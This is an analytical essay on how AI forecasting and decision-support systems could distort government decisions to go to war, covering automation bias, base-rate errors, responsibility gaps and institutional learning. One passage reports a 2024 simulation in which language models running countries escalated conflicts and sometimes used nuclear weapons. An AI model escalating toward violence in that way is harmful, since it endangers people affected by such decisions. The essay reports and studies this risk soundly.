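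Even a good record can mislead when the event is rare. A system could check every day whether a neighbour is about to attack, never miss a real attack, and give a false alarm on only one peaceful day in 1,000. If a real attack is coming on one day in 10,000, then over 10,000 days the system will give about 11 alarms, of which 10 will be false. Although the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a leader who goes to war because of an alarm will usually do so by mistake.

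Greater accuracy may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

None of this makes the user less responsible. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier. The computer sets the angle better than they can, and interfering makes a crash more likely. The pilots are right to defer, but they are still responsible for the aircraft. The objection from accuracy therefore counts only against the view that all deference is a failing.

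### From the gun operator to the head of government

Erskine moves quickly from the sentry gun to the decision to go to war. She expects software that estimates threats or forecasts casualties to cause automation bias in the war room, and sees no reason why governments would be less susceptible to it than individuals. But a head of government is in a very different position from someone guarding a border.

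She usually has more time. A government considering an intervention may deliberate for weeks, so it can look for evidence against a forecast. But the extra time may help less than one would hope, because time pressure did not make the pathologists follow bad AI advice more often, although it made their errors larger when they did.

A nuclear alert removes even that advantage, since a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Amoroso and colleagues point out that checking a faster AI warning could use up whatever time it saved, though some people hope such warnings would give leaders longer to think. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction instead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that a future officer in Petrov's position who is overconfident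 in AI might be less likely to suspect an error.

A leader has advisers who can challenge the machine's recommendation, which a gun operator may not. But people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, and Cummings thought a computer could in effect become another group member that the others pass responsibility to.

Political motives also affect how leaders use AI recommendations. A leader who already wants a war can quote a forecast that supports it and ignore one that does not. She is not deferring to the machine, although she may blame it later. Leaders also generally want to keep control over escalation, as the article on strategic stability notes, so they have a reason to resist a machine's advice.

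Finally, a leader gets little feedback. People often trust a system less after seeing it make mistakes, and someone who uses it every day has many chances to see them. A head of government makes few decisions about war, and the alternatives she rejects go untested, so she may have to rely on what others tell her about the system.

Experiments on identifying aircraft are therefore weak evidence of how presidents would behave. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, came closer by surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations, which does not suggest blind faith. But he measured the officers' attitudes, not how they would act in a crisis, and they would not be the ones deciding whether to go to war.

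### Who answers for a mistake

During the 2026 war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The strike was a battlefield decision, not a decision to go to war. Press reports, including O'Connor's, cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

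The explanations in the press have different implications. If an old record wrongly listed the building as a military site, analysts without AI might have made the same mistake. If officers followed the software despite having warnings in front of them, that would be automation bias in its strongest form. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, or whether both did.

Another objection to Erskine is that in some such cases nobody may be fully responsible. Blame normally requires some control over what happened and some chance of foreseeing it. If a system makes an error that its engineers could not predict and its users could not detect, none of them seems to deserve full blame, and the machine cannot deserve any. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Erskine's own theory leaves room for one because she accepts that circumstances can excuse a moral agent, so showing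 that a machine is not responsible does not prove that a particular person is.

The best reply separates duty from blame. A leader has a duty to make sure that a war is justified, even when she relies on opaque software. She also usually knows in advance that the software is opaque, so if she starts a war because of a forecast that nobody can explain, she is responsible for taking that risk, even if she could not have spotted the particular error. A junior officer has a better excuse if his superiors chose the system and told him to trust it.

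That narrows but does not close the gap for decisions to go to war. A leader might question her advisers carefully, check what she can and still act on a false warning of attack. Amoroso and colleagues note that legal scholars have done little work on states that use force in good faith against an attack that is not happening.

Kahn expects armed forces to write rules on who is responsible when autonomous systems cause accidents, as they already have for ships that run aground. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers weapons but not software that recommends targets or courses of action.

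## How reliance on AI could weaken judgement in leaders and states

Erskine uses the term "predicted permissibility" for the danger that an AI forecast will encourage leaders to be too sure that a war is justified, even when they accept full responsibility for it. Judging whether a war is a last resort, or whether it will do more good than harm, means comparing several uncertain futures. Erskine fears that a machine's forecast will bring "unwarranted certainty and singularity" to that judgement. Leaders may treat a probability as a fact, or consider one predicted future and neglect the others.

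The danger is greatest when a government wants to strike first. Some states and lawyers argue that the right to self-defence lets a state use force shortly before an attack it expects. On that view, an AI system's forecast could be the main evidence that a war is lawful.

False certainty could also keep a state out of a war, for instance if a system wrongly predicted that sanctions would work. Erskine expects it to make war look more acceptable, and the rules on going to war give this view some support. They forbid war unless an exception applies, and a wrong forecast of attack can seem to establish one. A wrong forecast of peace leaves the prohibition in place, though people could still die if a country fails to prepare for a real attack.

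### What a 70 per cent forecast means

The American system Raven Sentry reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with 70 per cent accuracy. It forecast when and where insurgents would attack and how many people would die. Its developers worked on it between 2019 and 2021. They trained a neural network, a program that finds patterns in large numbers of examples, to connect records of past violence with weather data, social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images.

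Erskine and Davis cite the 70 per cent figure without explaining what "accuracy" means. It could mean that the system predicted 70 per cent of attacks, or that 70 per cent of its warnings were followed by attacks. The difference is large when attacks are rare. The table shows how a hypothetical system would perform over 1,000 weeks if it gave an alarm before 70 per cent of attacks and a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. It compares a calm border, where attacks come in 2 per cent of weeks, with a long crisis, where they come in 20 per cent.

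| | Calm border | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with an attack | 20 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 14 | 140 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 12.5% | 64% |

On the calm border, only one alarm in eight is right. The alarm is still useful, because an attack is about six times as likely after one as in an average week, and a sensible government would check its other sources and perhaps move troops. But it is very poor evidence for starting a war. In the crisis, the same system's alarm would be right nearly two times in three. So a leader can't tell how likely an alarm is to be right without estimating how likely an attack was beforehand. Her advisers may disagree about that estimate, and she won't see their disagreement if the screen shows only a single percentage.

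Predicted permissibility depends partly on how software is designed, since software can show a range of forecasts and the assumptions behind each one. Human advisers can also sound too certain. Predicted permissibility is therefore a risk of using AI badly, and AI forecasts do not inevitably cause it.

A government that strikes first because of an AI system's warning may never find out whether the warning was right. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, compare AI advice with military codes. When a code fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, so the failure can be discovered. But if a state launches a pre-emptive strike because an AI system interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, it is almost impossible to show that the interpretation was wrong. Claims about the present are easier to check. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, inspectors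 could look for the weapons Saddam Hussein was supposed to have, and they found no stockpiles.

### How a state learns from a war

Iraq is also the main example in Erskine and Davis's argument about states. They think AI could weaken a state's capacity for "institutional learning", which has two stages. The state first examines its past conduct and commits itself to change, and then reforms its rules, procedures or structures. These reforms have to affect what the state does regardless of what its officials believe. A foreign minister may privately regret a war, but the state has not learned from it until it acts differently after she leaves. The argument relies on Erskine's view that a state can be an agent in its own right.

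Many people condemned Britain for joining the American-led invasion of Iraq. In 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced an inquiry under Sir John Chilcot. The inquiry reported in 2016 that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives, and that Saddam Hussein had not posed an imminent threat. The government then reviewed how information and advice reached the people who make national security decisions. In a 2018 handbook, *The Good Operation*, the Ministry of Defence told staff that anyone could challenge a plan and recommended having independent teams look for flaws in its assumptions.

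Erskine and Davis do not claim that these reforms will prevent another unjustified war. The case also shows how slowly a state can learn even without AI. Thirteen years passed between the invasion and the findings, and by then Tony Blair, who had taken Britain to war, had been out of office for nine years. States rarely make good use of their capacity to learn, so AI can do less damage to it.

They care about institutional learning because it allows outside criticism to change a state. In their view, a state needs this capacity to make norms of restraint its own, though it may have the capacity and still not do so. That is plausible if making norms its own means accepting them for good reasons. But a state can also obey them because it fears sanctions or defeat, which takes much less reflection. A state that had stopped learning might still keep the peace, so the weakest part of the argument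 is the inference that a loss of learning would lead to more wars.

### How AI could get in the way

Erskine and Davis expect AI to spread through government until it contributes to many stages of a decision. They call this "Borgs in the org", after the part-machine Borg in *Star Trek*. A leader could not exclude AI from a decision just by keeping it out of the meeting, because its output would already be in her advisers' papers.

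New AI systems would change who sends information to whom. Erskine and Davis think this would break existing chains of command and lines of accountability, and end the habits of review that went with them. They accept that a government might repair this kind of disruption over time.

Opacity could be a more lasting problem. An inquiry can question officials and read the minutes of their meetings. If an AI forecast had been decisive, investigators might find it on file but have no way to learn how the system reached it. Sarah Logan, another contributor to the project, suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that an inquiry could assign accountability without complete records or certainty. AI might also help investigators in one respect, because a forecast can be rerun and a leader's decision cannot. If a government kept the exact version of the system and the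 data it had used, investigators could run it again with different data and see whether the forecast changed.

Erskine and Davis also worry that AI will make governments more resistant to change. Organisations already resist change, which gives them some stability, and machine learning uses records of the past to interpret the present. Rhombus Power, the company that says it anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine, trained its models on about ten years of data and looked for events that had often followed one another. A method like this could miss a threat or a peaceful option that has no precedent. But human advisers also reason from the past, sometimes from one or two famous crises, so it is unclear whether AI would be worse.

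The last obstacle is what Erskine and Davis call institutional automation bias, which has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, many individuals defer to machines at different points, and the effects accumulate as information passes up to the leader. Suppose four officials independently review a forecast, and each has a 50 per cent chance of catching an error. All four will miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If deference cuts each official's chance of catching it to 10 per cent, all four will miss it about 66 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real reviews are seldom independent. Officials may assume that a colleague has already checked the forecast, or they may all check it with the same software.

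In the strong sense, deference becomes part of the state's procedures and culture. A ministry might give officials less time to check forecasts because the system has a good record, and later drop some of the checks. If it replaced the four careful reviews with one, the error would get through half the time, even though the remaining official was as careful as before. Telling officials to be more sceptical would not solve this, because the procedure would leave them too little chance to act on their doubts.

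Erskine and Davis call the combined result institutional atrophy, a gradual loss, through disuse, of the capacity for reflection and reform. They think that if it affected many states, the norms of restraint could decay, because they depend on states continuing to discuss and defend them.

### Evidence that people lose skills

Erskine and Davis offer this conceptual argument as a framework for later research, not as a finding about any government. The closest evidence is about individuals who lose skills after using AI.

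In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

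A fall of six percentage points in such a short time is striking, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The study also could not show whether the effect would last.

An older experiment suggests that automation may weaken thinking skills more than physical ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less automation than they were used to. The pilots could still fly reasonably well by hand but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display.

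Neither study is strong evidence about prime ministers, who rarely decide on war and so have little daily practice to lose. Intelligence analysts are a closer match, because they assess threats every day and could come to depend on a machine to do it. Osonde Osoba, who also contributed to the project, argues that losing some skills is part of useful specialisation. That may be true of routine work, but somebody still has to notice when the system is wrong.

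Even if analysts lost some of their skill, the state might still be able to learn. It could measure the loss, as Budzyń and colleagues did, and change its procedures in response.

### How AI could improve deliberation

Some of Erskine's collaborators think AI could help. In the 2026 collection that Erskine and Miller edited, the philosopher Karina Vold writes about the military commanders who advise leaders about going to war. She suggests that AI could compare and rank possible courses of action, help commanders picture a complicated situation, and warn them when they are too tired to think clearly. She stops short of recommending its use because she takes the risks seriously and leaves others to weigh them against the benefits.

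Whether AI that ranks options narrows deliberation, as Erskine fears, depends on what leaders would have considered without it. According to a 2023 American army handbook, a commander who is very short of time can have staff prepare just one course of action. A system that quickly compared several would give that commander more choice.

AI could also counter groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too easily. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo, another contributor, wants analysts and officials to challenge AI output routinely, and he thinks other AI systems could help them. REASON, an American intelligence research programme, is developing software that suggests evidence analysts have missed in their draft reports and points out weak reasoning. A similar tool might make leaders spell out how they expect to win a war, which they often leave vague.

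Such a tool could also give dangerous advice. When Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of simulated countries in 2024, the models tended to escalate conflicts and in some cases used nuclear weapons. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the results may no longer hold, but a government would need to run similar tests before relying on AI as a restraining influence.

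Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, comes closest to contradicting Erskine and Davis. In the 2025 policy report that Erskine compiled, he argues that AI could help armed forces learn faster by connecting what soldiers discover on the battlefield with the decisions of senior leaders, though success would depend almost entirely on people and their culture. Both sides could be right, because they mean different things by learning, and an army can get better at fighting without its government asking whether it should have gone to war.

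Rivalry inside governments might also protect leaders from relying on a single forecast. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly and may each develop their own AI systems. They fear that competing recommendations would increase deference and opacity. Yet a president who receives two conflicting forecasts has a reason to question both. This protection would be weaker if the organisations bought their systems from the same company, because the forecasts could then share the same faults.

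### Erskine's remedies

Erskine makes four recommendations about trust and deference in the policy report, which she prepared for Australia's Department of Defence:

- Teach leaders that these systems work by statistical inference and that their outputs are "data-driven guesses".
- State explicitly that responsibility for a decision to go to war stays with political and military leaders and the relevant government bodies.
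- Design systems without human-like features, and include warnings about their limits and reminders of the user's responsibility.
- Extend the norms of restraint to cover whether, when and how states may use AI in deciding on war.

Earlier experiments give reason to doubt that education and design will achieve much by themselves. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it more. In the drone-strike simulation, participants deferred to the robot despite being warned, and almost regardless of how human it seemed.

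Erskine and Davis make four more recommendations for institutions. Governments should plan new lines of accountability before AI disrupts the old ones, admit which steps in a decision nobody can audit, resist building deference into their procedures, and value human ideas for change alongside the machine's predictions. Protecting the time for checks is the most practical of these measures, and it would directly counter automation bias in the strong sense. The advice about opacity is less helpful, because an inquiry would still not know what to do about a step that governments admit nobody can audit.

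Other contributors make more specific recommendations. Davis, writing alone, wants experts in war and intelligence, not just technicians, to make the core decisions and to keep up their skills through continued training and assessment. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose a system's training data and limitations. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen wants governments to accept some inefficiency so that people have room to improvise when something happens that the machine cannot handle.

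Müller and colleagues focus on "integrators", the staff who fit a new system into an organisation and help people use it properly. To show why integrators are needed, they cite the case of American officials who discussed an imminent attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact. An AI system could perform well in tests and still fail in government for equally mundane reasons.

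The researchers consulted Australian officials about their recommendations, but the policy report includes no test results for them and names no government that has adopted them. Britain's defence ministry has had an office for challenging assumptions since 2022, but it predates the report and was not created specifically to deal with AI.

Erskine also sent a shorter version of the report to the UN Secretary-General. In December 2024 the General Assembly had asked him to gather views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, and he published a summary of the responses in June 2025. Erskine and Miller welcome this as an early sign that governments are considering more than AI's use on the battlefield, but the request created no new rules.

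The gap in international statements on military AI therefore remains. *The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality* says that legal research has a similar gap, because scholars have mainly studied AI in conflicts already under way.

Deeks urges Australia and its allies to say publicly how much care a state must take when it relies on AI in such decisions. She thinks a state that uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or some other recognised excuse applies. A government that went to war over an AI system's alarm without asking how often the system gives false alarms would struggle to argue that its mistake was reasonable.
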